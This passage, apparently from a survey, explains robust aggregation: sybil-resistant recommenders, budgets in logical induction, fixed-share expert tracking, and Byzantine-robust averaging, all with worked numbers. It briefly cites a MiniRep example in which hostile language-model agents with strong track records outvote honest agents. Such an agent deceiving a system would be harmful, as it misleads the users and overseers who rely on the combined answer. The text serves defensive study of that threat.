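Defending against a thousand times as many fake accounts roughly doubles the wait. A rater who is right four times out of five needs about twice as many ratings in either case. The last column shows how much lower Ana's total error would have been if the system had trusted this rater from the start. This reduction is well above the 1 unit of damage that all the fake accounts together can do, so losing the early advice of even one excellent rater can add more to Ana's error than the attackers' false advice can.

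Occasional raters lose the most. If n is 1,000, a person who rates ten films correctly and then leaves the site ends with about 3% of full influence. If n is a million, that person ends with 0.003%. The bound on discarded information is the same for everyone, but an occasional rater may never supply enough information to exceed it.

### Why every robust recommender pays this price

Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, prove that any (n, c)-robust recommender must discard an amount of information of order log(n/c), the lower bound mentioned earlier. The Influence Limiter's loss is within a constant factor of this bound.

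The fake accounts in their proof rate at random, which is enough because some will build up perfect records by luck. If each account tosses a coin for every film, its chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so among a thousand such accounts, about one will have a perfect record after ten films. Among a million, about one will have a perfect record after twenty. That account's rating of the next film will still be no better than chance. In the film example, a coin-tosser with full influence moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1 at random, which raises the expected error from 0.25 to 0.41.

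The system therefore has to keep limiting raters with ten correct answers if it expects a thousand fake accounts, and raters with twenty if it expects a million. It also has to limit an honest expert with the same record, because it can't tell the expert from the lucky coin-tosser. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about films, Ana or the algorithm.

If there is no limit on the number of fake accounts that rate by coin toss, enough of them will include one that matches an honest rater's record, however long that record is. Resnick and Sami conclude that a recommender robust against unlimited fake accounts would have to discard all information from genuine raters, which would make it useless.

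The logarithm makes this less severe in practice. An attacker would need about 10³⁰ accounts to match a perfect record over a hundred films by luck. A designer can choose a large n, but still needs some reason to believe that no attacker will exceed it.

### Making fake identities expensive

In *DSybil*, Yu, Shi and colleagues say their defence can withstand "an unlimited number of sybil identities over time", where a sybil is a fake identity. Their guarantee depends on how many fake identities vote on the same item, so it does not contradict the impossibility result. If that number never exceeds M, the user receives on the order of D log M bad recommendations, where D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes cover a large share, such as 60%, of the good items. This bound holds even if an attacker keeps replacing old accounts with new ones forever.

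To keep M finite, DSybil requires every account that votes on an item to solve a computational puzzle at regular intervals once the item's votes pass some threshold, such as a billion. If the puzzle takes one minute a week, one machine can keep about 10,000 accounts going, since a week has 10,080 minutes. An attacker who controls a million machines can then cast about 10 billion votes, a number whose natural logarithm is only about 23.

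Yu and colleagues tested the design on a year of data from Digg. With up to 10 billion fake voters on each item and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of recommendations were bad. The figure fell to 6% for someone who had used the system for a day before the attack, and to 4% after a month, because the system had learned which honest voters to trust.

Simply counting votes would fail badly under the same conditions. Yu and colleagues point out that perhaps only 1% or 0.1% of honest users vote on any given item. Even if every machine in a network of 100,000 could run only one account, outvoting those accounts would take 10 million to 100 million honest users.

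In DSybil, voters also gain no trust by voting for an item that already has enough support from voters the user trusts. The low error rates depend on D being small, which is the case when a few prolific voters cover most of the good items, as they did in the real systems Yu and colleagues examined. If honest votes were spread thinly over many people, D would be large and the guarantee weak. But Yu and colleagues criticize some earlier designs with proven guarantees for assuming that every user votes in every round and always in the same order, which real users don't do.

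### Letting the total grow with the number of attackers

A designer who cannot estimate the number of attackers can instead accept a total loss that grows with that number. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* takes this approach in its protocol for pairs of users. It measures loss as the amount by which the honest users' total payoff falls short of what they would have earned by dealing only with one another. When each user has had k opportunities to interact, each dishonest user has added at most on the order of k^(2/3) to this loss. Any protocol must sometimes lose on the order of k^(1/2) per dishonest user just to gather enough evidence to identify them.

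These amounts do not shrink as more attackers join. If the share of honest users falls from one half to one hundredth, the bound on each honest user's average loss becomes fifty times larger. For the Influence Limiter, a fiftyfold increase in n adds only 3.9 to ln(n/c). The two guarantees measure different things, so we can compare only how they grow. By that comparison, equal slices of a fixed total do much better when fake identities are easy to create. An advantage of the pairwise protocol is that nobody needs to guess in advance how many users are dishonest.

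The same work also shows how a strict budget can hurt honest users. Its protocol gives each user digital currency to keep track of who owes favours to whom. In the early versions, a user who ran out of currency could no longer interact. Manipulators could hoard currency until honest users had too little to deal with one another, and issuing more would have let the manipulators run up large debts. The final protocol lets users keep interacting however little currency they have, but it gives less weight to the payoffs of those with very little. It measures gains and losses by the change in the logarithm of wealth, so losing half of one's currency always counts as a loss of 0.69 units.

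### A market with infinitely many traders

All of these systems have finitely many participants at any time. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a learner that takes advice from an infinite list of participants. They study how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For instance, someone who has not calculated a remote digit of π might reasonably give a 10% probability to its being a 7.

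They treat these probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the traders buy and sell at the market's prices, while a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. The traders are computer programs, and the list contains every trading strategy that runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for efficient computation. It therefore includes good and bad strategies, and any efficient strategy an enemy could devise.

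A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A learner is called a logical inductor if no trader on the list can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a learner has many good properties. For example, if no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the learner comes to assign them probabilities that match their frequencies.

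To build one, they combine all the traders into a single large trader, TradingFirm, and then set prices from which TradingFirm cannot profit. But bad traders' losses can hide a good trader's profits. Suppose one member of the firm makes a dollar every day by exploiting a mistake in the prices, and another loses a dollar every day. The firm breaks even, so the prices look sound even though the first trader is exploiting them. Each trader needs a budget so that the bad ones cannot keep cancelling out a good one's profits.

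### How the Budgeter scales a trade

The part of the algorithm that enforces a budget is called the Budgeter. It has to act before anyone knows how much a trader has lost, because many of the trader's shares concern statements that are still undecided. So it considers every plausible world, meaning every way of calling statements true or false that is consistent, by simple propositional logic, with the theorems proved so far. For a budget of b dollars, the rule is

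budgeted trade = planned trade × the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of 1 / max(1, loss on today's trade / (b + value of earlier trades)).

The expression b + value of earlier trades is the money the trader would have left in that world. If today's loss would not exceed that amount in any plausible world, the multiplier is 1 and the trade goes ahead in full. Otherwise the Budgeter shrinks the trade until the trader can afford it in the worst plausible world.

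Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 wants to buy 20 shares in an undecided statement at 40 cents each, and two worlds are plausible.

| | Statement false | Statement true |
|---|---|---|
| Value of earlier trades | −$6 | +$5 |
| Money left | $4 | $15 |
| Result of buying 20 shares | −$8 | +$12 |
| Fraction of the trade it can afford | one half | all of it |

The Budgeter allows 10 shares. If the statement is false, the trader will have lost exactly its $10.

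The Budgeter also blocks all further trades if the trader's original trades, before any scaling, would have put it at −b or worse on some earlier day, in a world that was plausible on that day. The original plan in the example would have put the trader at −$14, so it can never trade again on a budget of $10, even if the statement is proved true the next day.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a trader under these rules never loses more than its budget b, and that a trader whose possible losses always stay smaller than b trades exactly as it would without a budget. An exploiting trader's losses are bounded by definition, so some whole-number budget is large enough never to restrict it, but nobody knows in advance which one.

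### Why the firm never loses more than $2

TradingFirm avoids this problem by entering every trader at every whole-number budget at once. It multiplies the trades of trader k's copy with budget b by a weight of 2^(−k−b). For example, the first trader's copy with a $1 budget has a weight of one quarter, and its copy with a $2 budget has a weight of one eighth. Trader k starts only on day k, which keeps the daily calculation finite.

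A copy can cost the firm at most its weight times its budget. The first trader's copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and $4 can cost up to 25, 25, 19 and 12.5 cents respectively, and all its copies together can cost up to $1. The second trader's copies can cost up to 50 cents in total, the third's up to 25 cents, and so on, so the whole infinite list can cost at most $2.

Shrinking weights keep the total amount at risk finite only if the budgets grow more slowly than the weights shrink. If the budgets were $2, $4, $8 and so on, with the same weights as before, every copy of the first trader would put 50 cents at risk, and the total over infinitely many copies would be infinite.

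If one copy's profits grow without limit, the firm's profits do too. The firm is worth at least 2^(−k−b) times that copy's profit, minus the $2 that all the other copies together might lose. However small the weight 2^(−k−b) is, it stays fixed as the copy's profit grows, so the weighted profit eventually outgrows the $2 and keeps growing.

In the last step, another part of the algorithm, MarketMaker, chooses prices that prevent this by examining how much the firm would buy or sell at each possible set of prices. If the firm would buy a share at anything below 60 cents and sell it at anything above, MarketMaker sets the price at about 60 cents. If the firm would buy at any price, MarketMaker sets the price at or near $1, where a share can gain almost nothing more. Because traders must respond to prices without sudden jumps, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist.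 On day n the firm can make at most 2^(−n) dollars, so it makes less than $1 over all time. Since the firm cannot exploit these prices, no trader on the list can either.

### What a small budget costs a good trader

The same numbers also limit how much a trader can win before the prices must reflect what it knows. The firm always makes less than $1, and the other copies can lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can be ahead by at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the tenth trader on a budget of $5, that is about $98,000. A trader that doubles its money every day could get from $1 to that limit in 17 days, but one that makes a dollar a day could keep winning for more than two centuries.

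The amount becomes far larger if the trader loses money before it starts to profit. Suppose a trader's worst possible position falls to −$25 before its strategy begins to pay. By then, all its copies with budgets of $25 or less have closed. The remaining copies, with budgets of $26 or more, carry 2^(−25) of the trader's original weight, or about 3 parts in 100 million.

| Worst position before the trader profits | Share of its weight that survives |
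|---|---|
| −$1 | 50% |
| −$5 | 3.1% |
| −$10 | 0.1% |
| −$25 | 0.000003% |

The smallest surviving budget is now $26, and if this is the tenth trader, the corresponding limit on that copy's winnings is about $206 billion. The guarantee still holds, because a trader that profits forever will eventually pass any fixed amount, but the guarantee may take an extremely long time to have any effect. Bad luck alone can close a sound trader's smaller accounts.

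The trader can avoid much of this penalty by making smaller trades. The same strategy at one twenty-fifth of the size falls only to −$1 and keeps half its weight, although its later profits are also 25 times smaller. The list contains this smaller version because it includes every polynomial-time strategy. Whether the smaller version affects prices more than the original depends on where it appears in the list, since each later place halves its weight.

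### Why the guarantee gives no deadline

The Influence Limiter lets a designer calculate how many correct ratings an honest newcomer needs. Logical induction gives no comparable figure, because its criterion rules out only unlimited profits. A market could quote absurd prices for its first million days and still meet the criterion, as long as its later prices kept traders' profits from growing without limit.

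Garrabrant and colleagues show that no improvement to the budgets could supply a general deadline. Such a deadline would be a computable formula that gave, for every provable statement, the day after which its price would always be above 99%, and likewise for 99.9% and every higher level. A program could use the formula to decide whether any statement was provable, by searching for a proof while checking the statement's price against the deadlines. The search would find a proof if one existed, and otherwise the price would settle below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. But logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide provability for every statement in theories of this strength, so no such formula can exist for any logical inductor.

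Useful limits may still exist for particular traders and statements. Garrabrant and colleagues did not try to make the algorithm fast, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Budgets in other market models of reasoning

A simpler design for markets of this kind gives each new trader a single budget half the size of the previous trader's, instead of running a copy of each trader for every budget. The budgets are set so that all the traders together bring at most $1. To keep losses within these budgets, the market makes traders hold full collateral. A trader that sells a borrowed share for 70 cents has to add 30 cents of its own, because the share may turn out to be worth $1. This makes the worst-world calculation part of every trade.

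Giving traders ever smaller budgets works well when they can buy tiny fractions of a share, but less well when the market sells control over a decision. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces markets that sell control back to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of 1985, in which simple rules bid for the right to act. Eric Baum's Hayek machine of 1999 gave the bidders stricter property rights.

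In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's general version, the programs hold an auction for control at every step. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, chooses an action, collects any reward and then receives the next winner's bid. A program that pays 5, earns a reward of 1 and sells control for 5.5 gains 1.5. One that pays 5, leaves things in a worse state and can sell control for only 2 loses 3. No program can bid more than it owns, so one that keeps leaving things worse soon can't buy control.

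New programs join one at a time with an allowance, whose size Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh leave open. Suppose the winning bid in an auction for control is 5 units. If every newcomer received 5, an endless series of bad programs could each buy control once and do damage. If each allowance were half the previous one, a good program that arrived late might have only a thousandth of a unit and never get a chance to show what it could do. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into many goods and having programs bid for small quantities of each. This would make a small allowance more useful, but they have not yet shown how to fit standard learning problems into this form.

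*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) keeps the auction but drops the fixed total. Its learner faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses compete to make each decision by recommending an option and promising a reward. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid and receives the reward from its option. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from an option worth 0.5 on average loses an average of 0.4 each time it wins, so with a starting wealth of 4 it can pay the full 0.9 about eight times.

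Each hypothesis also keeps receiving allowances, which add up to an infinite amount over time, so even one with a long losing record will be able to bid again. These allowances do little harm in the long run because the total the learner hands out in each round shrinks towards zero. No hypothesis can go into debt, so winning bids can never exceed actual rewards in total by more than the allowances handed out so far. If the learner has handed out 100 units after 10,000 rounds, winning bids have exceeded rewards by at most 0.01 a round on average. If it has handed out 1,000 units after a million rounds, the average excess is at most 0.001.

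## The case for renewing stakes so that lapsed components can return

A one-off stake does nothing to help a lapsed component return, unlike the repeated allowances of Oesterheld and colleagues. This is a problem whenever the best component changes. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, list reasons why the best component might change. The process behind the outcomes may shift, components may learn from their mistakes at different speeds, and a good component may temporarily perform poorly. Simple statistical models often predict best while data are scarce, and a more complex one overtakes them later.

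Suppose a weather model falls 50 nats behind the leader, then is upgraded and beats the leader by 0.1 nats a round. With one-off stakes, its weight has shrunk to e^(−50) of the leader's, so it needs 500 rounds to draw level, and for most of that time the learner follows the worse model. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) gives this as the reason for combining inflation forecasts with fixed share instead of a one-off mixture. The paper's forecaster can also add a new model with little or no starting weight, because fixed share will give it some later.

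The other objection concerns the weakness of any net-loss cap, which is that a trusted component can turn hostile and spend its whole lead.

### The fixed-share update

Fixed share comes from Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*. After each ordinary update, every component gives up a fraction α of its weight, and the learner divides the proceeds equally among all N components. In the notation of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, the rule is

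new weight = α/N + (1 − α) × updated weight.

Setting α to zero recovers the one-off mixture, and setting it to 1 makes the learner forget everything after each round. With α = 0.001 and a hundred components, no weight can fall below one in 100,000. The upgraded weather model would then catch up within about 115 rounds.

The natural comparator is now a sequence of components, such as the first model for 3,000 rounds, then the seventh for 2,000, and so on. Under log loss, the regret against any sequence with k switches over T rounds is at most

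(k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α)).

With a hundred components, 10,000 rounds, ten switches and α = 0.001, the first term is 51 nats, for identifying the eleven components in the sequence. The second is 69 nats, for locating the ten switches, and the third is 10 nats, for the weight the leader loses in rounds without a switch. The total is about 130 nats, whereas a one-off mixture has a regret of at most 4.6 nats against the best single component.

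The 130 nats are measured against a harder standard, the best sequence of components. Judging by these bounds, renewal is worthwhile if that sequence beats the best single component by more than about 125 nats, or 0.0125 nats a round. Fixed share can beat its best component, but a one-off mixture never can, because the probability it gives the whole sequence of outcomes is an average of its components' probabilities.

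*Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) shows this on records of hard-drive failures. In a quarterly test, every version of fixed share with a sharing rate of at least 1/T beat the best single forecaster by 394 to 420 log units. In a yearly test, the margin was 518 to 527. Always following the forecaster with the best record so far did worse than the best single forecaster, by 58 and 408 units respectively. Some of fixed share's gain must come from blending forecasts, because in the quarterly test the best sequence of forecasters with three switches beat the best single forecaster by only 355 units. The forecasters were non-adversarial statistical models, so the test supports renewal as a response to change but provides little evidence about hostile components.

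### A cap on drawdown

Consider any run of L consecutive rounds that starts after the first. When the run begins, each component holds at least α/N of the weight, and sharing then takes at most a fraction α of that in each round. By the averaging argument from the one-off case,

learner's probability over the run ≥ (α/N) × (1 − α)^(L−1) × component's probability over the run.

Over the run, the learner therefore loses at most ln(N/α) nats more than any component, plus about α nats per round. With the numbers above, that is 11.5 nats plus 1 nat per thousand rounds. The bound doesn't depend on anything that happened before the run, so fixed share caps drawdowns.

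Suppose a learner has 100 components, and component A beats each of the others by 0.1 nats a round for a thousand rounds, which gives it a lead of 100 nats. A then turns hostile and loses 1 nat a round more than component B, while the other 98 do no better than A.

| | One-off stakes | Fixed share, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| B's weight relative to A's when A turns | e^(−100) | at least 1 in 100,000 |
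| A's extra loss before B draws level | 100 nats | at most 11.5 nats |
| Learner's position 100 rounds after A turns | 3.9 nats behind B | at least 83 nats ahead of B |

The one-off learner loses everything it gained from A, while the fixed-share learner keeps most of it. If all 99 other components had stayed sound, they would together have held about 0.001 of the weight, and A would have lost control after only 6.9 nats.

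The cap limits the learner's total loss over a run of rounds, but all of that loss can come in one round. If A holds nearly all the weight and gives zero probability to something that happens, and only B predicted it, the learner can lose the full 11.5 nats at once.

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, Koolen and colleagues, 2016) calculates the exact worst case for fixed share on every interval and proves that no other algorithm offers a better set of guarantees. To lose at most 11.5 nats to any component in any round, a learner must always give each component at least e^(−11.5) of the weight, or about one in 100,000. With a hundred components, the leader can then hold at most 0.999 of the weight, so the learner loses 0.001 nats in each round where only the leader is right. The paper also shows that giving up all protection in early rounds would reduce the learner's loss in later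 rounds by at most a constant number of nats.

The switching bound follows from the interval bound. A sequence with ten switches has eleven intervals, and adding up their worst cases gives the 130 nats.

The difference between the two kinds of learner can also be used to detect changes in conditions. In *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts*, Markovich and Puchkin (2024) run fixed share next to ordinary exponential weighting and track the gap between their total losses. The gap stays small while conditions are stable and grows quickly after a change.

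### What renewal costs

Renewal also gives stakes to components that don't deserve them. To work out how much harm they can do, it helps to treat fixed share as a mixture that needs no renewal. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) describes it as a Bayesian mixture whose members are whole sequences of components. The starting weight of a sequence is the chance of generating it with a procedure that picks the first component at random and then, before each later round, either keeps the current component, with probability 1 − α, or picks again at random from all N. There are a huge number of sequences, but the learner needs only N weights to average over them all.

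The damage bound below is a derivation from this reading, not a published theorem. Suppose m of the N components are bad. A random sequence avoids them in the first round with probability 1 − m/N. In each later round, a sequence that has avoided them so far moves to a bad one with probability mα/N. The sequences that never use a bad component therefore hold a starting weight of

(1 − m/N) × (1 − mα/N)^(T−1).

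Taken alone, these sequences form a fixed-share learner over the good components, each of which receives almost exactly the same small share as before. The full learner's probability for the outcomes is at least this starting weight times the smaller learner's probability. Taking logarithms,

damage ≤ −ln(1 − m/N) − (T − 1) ln(1 − mα/N).

The first term is the one-off damage cap from before, and the second is the price of renewal. For a hundred components and α = 0.001, the bound gives these figures in nats:

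| Bad components | One-off stakes | Fixed share, 10,000 rounds | Fixed share, a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.69 | 5.7 | 501 |

The bound is tight. A component that gives zero probability to every outcome loses all its weight each round and then receives another 0.00001. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds 0.11 nats to the learner's loss.

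As with one-off stakes, an attacker cannot get around this cap by timing its attacks. If component A regains the learner's trust and turns hostile again, it can make the learner lose another 11 nats only if its good forecasts have first improved the learner's score by nearly as much. Fixed share therefore also caps net loss, at a limit that rises slowly.

The rise is a serious problem only if the designer keeps the same α for a much longer period. Dividing α by a hundred would bring the damage over a million rounds back to 0.11 nats for one bad component and 5.7 for fifty, while raising the drawdown limit only from 11.5 nats to 16.1. The tradeoff is as lopsided as it was for starting stakes.

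The shares need not be equal either, since Koolen and de Rooij's version lets the learner divide the shared weight in any fixed proportions. Suppose the fifty bad components are newcomers, and the learner gives all newcomers together 1% of both the starting weight and each round's shared weight. Their damage over 10,000 rounds then falls from 5.7 nats to 0.11. If one of the newcomers turns out to be excellent, the learner may lose 15.4 nats to it, instead of 11.5, before it takes over. This requires a way to tell newcomers from established components, but not knowledge of which newcomers are bad.

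### Choosing the sharing rate

The figure of 130 nats assumes a correct guess at the number of switches. Setting α ten times too high, at 0.01, raises the bound to 197 nats, because the leader gives away too much weight in every round. Setting it ten times too low raises the bound only to 144 nats. Koolen and de Rooij see two drawbacks in fixed share. It needs this tuning, and its regret keeps growing even if the best component never changes again.

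Lowering the rate over time addresses both. Adamskiy and colleagues derive one such schedule by giving every component an imaginary copy for each round. The copy for round 500 sleeps through the first 499 rounds, with its weight frozen, and then repeats the component's forecasts. The learner runs an ordinary one-off mixture over all the copies. This resembles TradingFirm in logical induction, which enters each trader at every budget, except that the copies differ in starting date. A hundred components over 10,000 rounds need a million copies, but the learner can merge all the awake copies of a component into one weight, and the result is exactly fixed share. If all copies have the same stake, the sharing rate in round t is about 1/t. Others had separately proposed restarting the whole learner each round and mixing the restarted versions, which leads to the same rule.

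The next table gives worst cases in nats for a hundred components over 10,000 rounds. The first two columns of figures come from formulas by Adamskiy and colleagues, and the last column applies the damage derivation to each schedule.

| Sharing rate | Regret to the best component overall | Regret to the best component from round 5,000 on | Damage from one bad component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-off stakes) | 4.6 | no limit | 0.010 |
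| 0.001 | 14.6 | 16.5 | 0.11 |
| 1/t | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.10 |
| 1/t² | 5.3 | 21.6 | 0.017 |

The 1/t² schedule comes close to the one-off mixture on overall regret and on damage, and it still lets a lapsed component return. A component that returns late has a weaker guarantee, because the limit on its regret grows with twice the logarithm of the starting round. Adamskiy and colleagues prove that the rates must have a finite total for a guarantee to depend on when an interval starts but not on how long it lasts. The 1/t² rates have a finite total, which also limits the damage a bad minority can do over all time. The 1/t rates add up to infinity, like Oesterheld and colleagues' allowances, although the total grows very slowly.

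A fast-falling schedule works well when one component eventually stays the best, as can happen when choosing between a simple and a complex statistical model. It works poorly when a component may turn hostile after a long time, because by then the others receive hardly any new weight.

Another option is to learn the rate from the data. According to Koolen and de Rooij, a mixture over all possible values of α has a loss at most 0.69 + ½ ln T nats higher than that of the best fixed value. In the example with ten switches, that means about 135 nats without any tuning, compared with 152 for the 1/t schedule. Bousquet explains in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms* that the increase is small because learning how often the best component changes is no harder than estimating the bias of a coin. But the method is slow, because the work grows with the square of the number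 of rounds. A small set of well-chosen rates is faster and nearly as good.

*Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) uses such a set to decide how far an investor should rely on forecasts of unknown quality. In each round the learner can play safe, follow the forecast or do the reverse of what it recommends. The reverse option is useful because a source that is reliably wrong is as informative as one that is reliably right. The method runs several fixed-share learners with different rates side by side and combines them with Hedge. The comparator may switch among the three actions at any time, and the bound on the learner's extra loss relative to it depends on how often it switches. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) goes further and uses a policy to control the sharing step. The policy is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models.

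### Bounded losses and short intervals

When the learner counts mistakes, renewal raises the regret bound more. With the best settings, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' bound is about 826 mistakes for a hundred components, 10,000 rounds and ten switches, compared with 152 against the best single component. Most of this comes from the faster learning rate needed to keep up with the switches, which adds to the disagreement term in every round. A hostile component can also time its errors to exploit a fixed rate. Herbster and Warmuth also gave a version for bounded losses whose regret depends on the total loss of the best sequence instead of the number of rounds. It does much better when some sequence of components is nearly always right.

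The drawdown cap also becomes weaker. If the designer knows that the dangerous intervals last at most a thousand rounds and tunes the learner for that length, the bound is 79 mistakes on any of them. Without that knowledge, the bound for fixed share is of order √(T ln(NT)), according to *Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* (2019). For 10,000 rounds and a hundred components, this expression is about 370. A learner can make at most 100 mistakes in 100 rounds, so a component could turn hostile for that long without breaking the guarantee.

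*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) therefore aims for regret that scales with the length of the interval. Its method runs a separate learner on each of many intervals of different lengths and combines the learners. On an interval of τ rounds, the regret is of order √τ × ln T, and *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) reports that a later method reduced this to √(τ ln T). For 100 rounds out of 10,000, the second expression is about 30, so the guarantee becomes informative again.

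Research in 2026 has extended these results to learners that choose a point in a continuous space, such as a set of investment proportions, where the best choice may drift instead of jumping. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) shows how to make any algorithm with a good switching guarantee follow a drifting comparator, without changing the algorithm. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) penalizes the learner whenever it changes its decision. It proves that an established method for this setting, if it never restarts, can have regret proportional to T even when the comparator changes only once. Restarting the method on many timescales and combining the copies gives what the paper describes as the first guarantee for this setting that scales with interval length. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) finds that a small change to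 an existing algorithm preserves its regret bound for drifting comparators when the learner is penalized for moving.

### Where the renewed weight goes

Fixed share moves weight in every round, even when no component's weight is low. The learner can instead raise a component's weight only when it falls below a floor of α/N, and scale down the others to compensate. This is the projection update, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove essentially the same regret bound for it. Robinson and Herbster (2021), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, recommend it where changing the weights costs money. If the components are stocks in a portfolio, fixed share sells a little of the best performers every day, while projection makes no additional trades as long as every holding stays above the floor.

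Lu and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert*, build the floor into the update. For ten switches in 10,000 rounds, they would set it at 0.000011 for each of a hundred components, close to the value used above. Their bounds for mistake-counting losses shrink when the best sequence has small losses or when all the losses change slowly from one round to the next. One version of the second bound doesn't require knowing in advance how fast the losses change.

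Equal shares give former leaders no advantage over components that have never done well. A weather service may find that one model is best every summer and another every winter, while the other 98 are never best. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) instead distributes the shared weight according to the learner's own past weights. In the simplest version, a component's share is proportional to its average weight over all earlier rounds. Suppose the summer model held nearly all the weight in half of those rounds. With α = 0.001, it receives about 0.0005 a round instead of 0.00001, so its return adds about 7.6 nats to the loss instead of 11.5. A second version favours recent rounds and has better bounds, but its exact form has to store every past set of weights.

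The benefit depends on the number of components. With two models alternating through ten switches in 10,000 rounds, the best earlier bound for a method with memory is 167 nats when there are a hundred components, worse than the 130 for fixed share. With a million components, the bound is 186 nats with memory and 231 for fixed share. Robinson and Herbster explain that the earlier method in effect incurs two penalties for each switch, one for putting a component to sleep and one for waking another. Their own algorithm avoids this double penalty the first time it meets each component. If there are enough components, its bound is better than that of fixed share whenever at least one switch returns to an earlier leader.

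Basing shares on past weights also favours a component that once predicted well but now fails. Suppose A leads for 5,000 rounds and then gives zero probability to every outcome for another 5,000. After the first failure, fixed share renews A's stake at 0.00001 a round, which adds another 0.05 nats to the learner's loss. If the shares follow average past weights, A's earlier lead makes its renewed stake larger, and the added loss is about 3.5 nats.

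## The case for limiting influence at each decision

A drawdown cap still lets a trusted component do all its permitted harm in one round, as component A could in the fixed-share example. If that round matters more than the others, a limit on the total helps little. Designers who distrust track records therefore want each decision to be safe whatever the components did before it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, argue for limiting influence at each decision in groups of language-model agents that all answer the same question. In their example, ten agents are asked for the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven give the correct answer, (3, −1), and three hostile agents with excellent records all give (3, 1). If the system weights votes by past performance, and each hostile agent has more than 7/3 times the weight of an honest one, the wrong answer wins, whereas a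 plain majority vote would have chosen the correct one. An agent's reliability also varies from one kind of task to another, so even an honest agent's record is a weak guide to its next answer.

A defender of records can reply that such attacks do little damage on average. Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, study recommenders that in effect mix two forecasts, one learned from honest ratings and one from manipulated ratings. If a fraction r of the data is manipulated, the average distortion over a user's first n ratings is at most (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)) nats. The total distortion is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r)) nats, which is the damage cap for a fixed starting stake of r. With 10% manipulated data, a system that would otherwise predict 80% of ratings correctly can still predict 75% correctly by waiting until each new user has rated 21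 products. But a dishonest vendor may care about only one product, and the same bound would allow a shift of up to 23 percentage points on that product if the other predictions stayed accurate.

### Combining reports when some are false

Statisticians have long studied how to combine numbers when some of them are false. Most recent work on the problem concerns distributed training, in which many workers help a server train a model. Each worker uses its own data to compute an update, a list of numbers for adjusting the model's parameters, and the server normally averages the updates. Some workers may be faulty or hostile and send anything. Researchers call these workers Byzantine. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a single Byzantine worker can skew the average by any amount.

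Suppose four honest workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter, an average of 1.05, and a hostile worker reports 1,000. The average of all five is about 201. The median, or middle value, is 1.1. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, is also 1.1. Whatever the hostile worker reports, both rules give a result between 1.0 and 1.1.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proposes centred clipping, in which the server starts from a guess and counts each update as no further from that guess than a set limit. If the guess is 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the hostile report of 1,000 counts as 1.5. It moves the average of five reports by 0.1, and the result is 1.14.

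The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of false inputs that lets an attacker move the output any distance. For the average, one false input is enough. The median limits the attacker until half the inputs are false. A trimmed mean does so as long as it drops at least as many values from each end as there are false inputs. No rule can have a breakdown point above one half, because if five workers report values near 0 and five report values near 1,000, there is no way to tell from the values which five are honest.

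Dong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning*, give the hostile shares for which they can bound each rule's error:

| Rule | How it combines the updates | Hostile share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Median | takes the middle value for each parameter | under 1/2 |
| Trimmed mean | drops the extremes for each parameter and averages the rest | under 1/2 |
| Krum | picks the one update closest to its nearest neighbours | under 1/2 |
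| FABA | repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average | under 1/3 |
| Centred clipping | limits how far each update can pull a starting guess | up to 1/10 |

### How accurate the result can be

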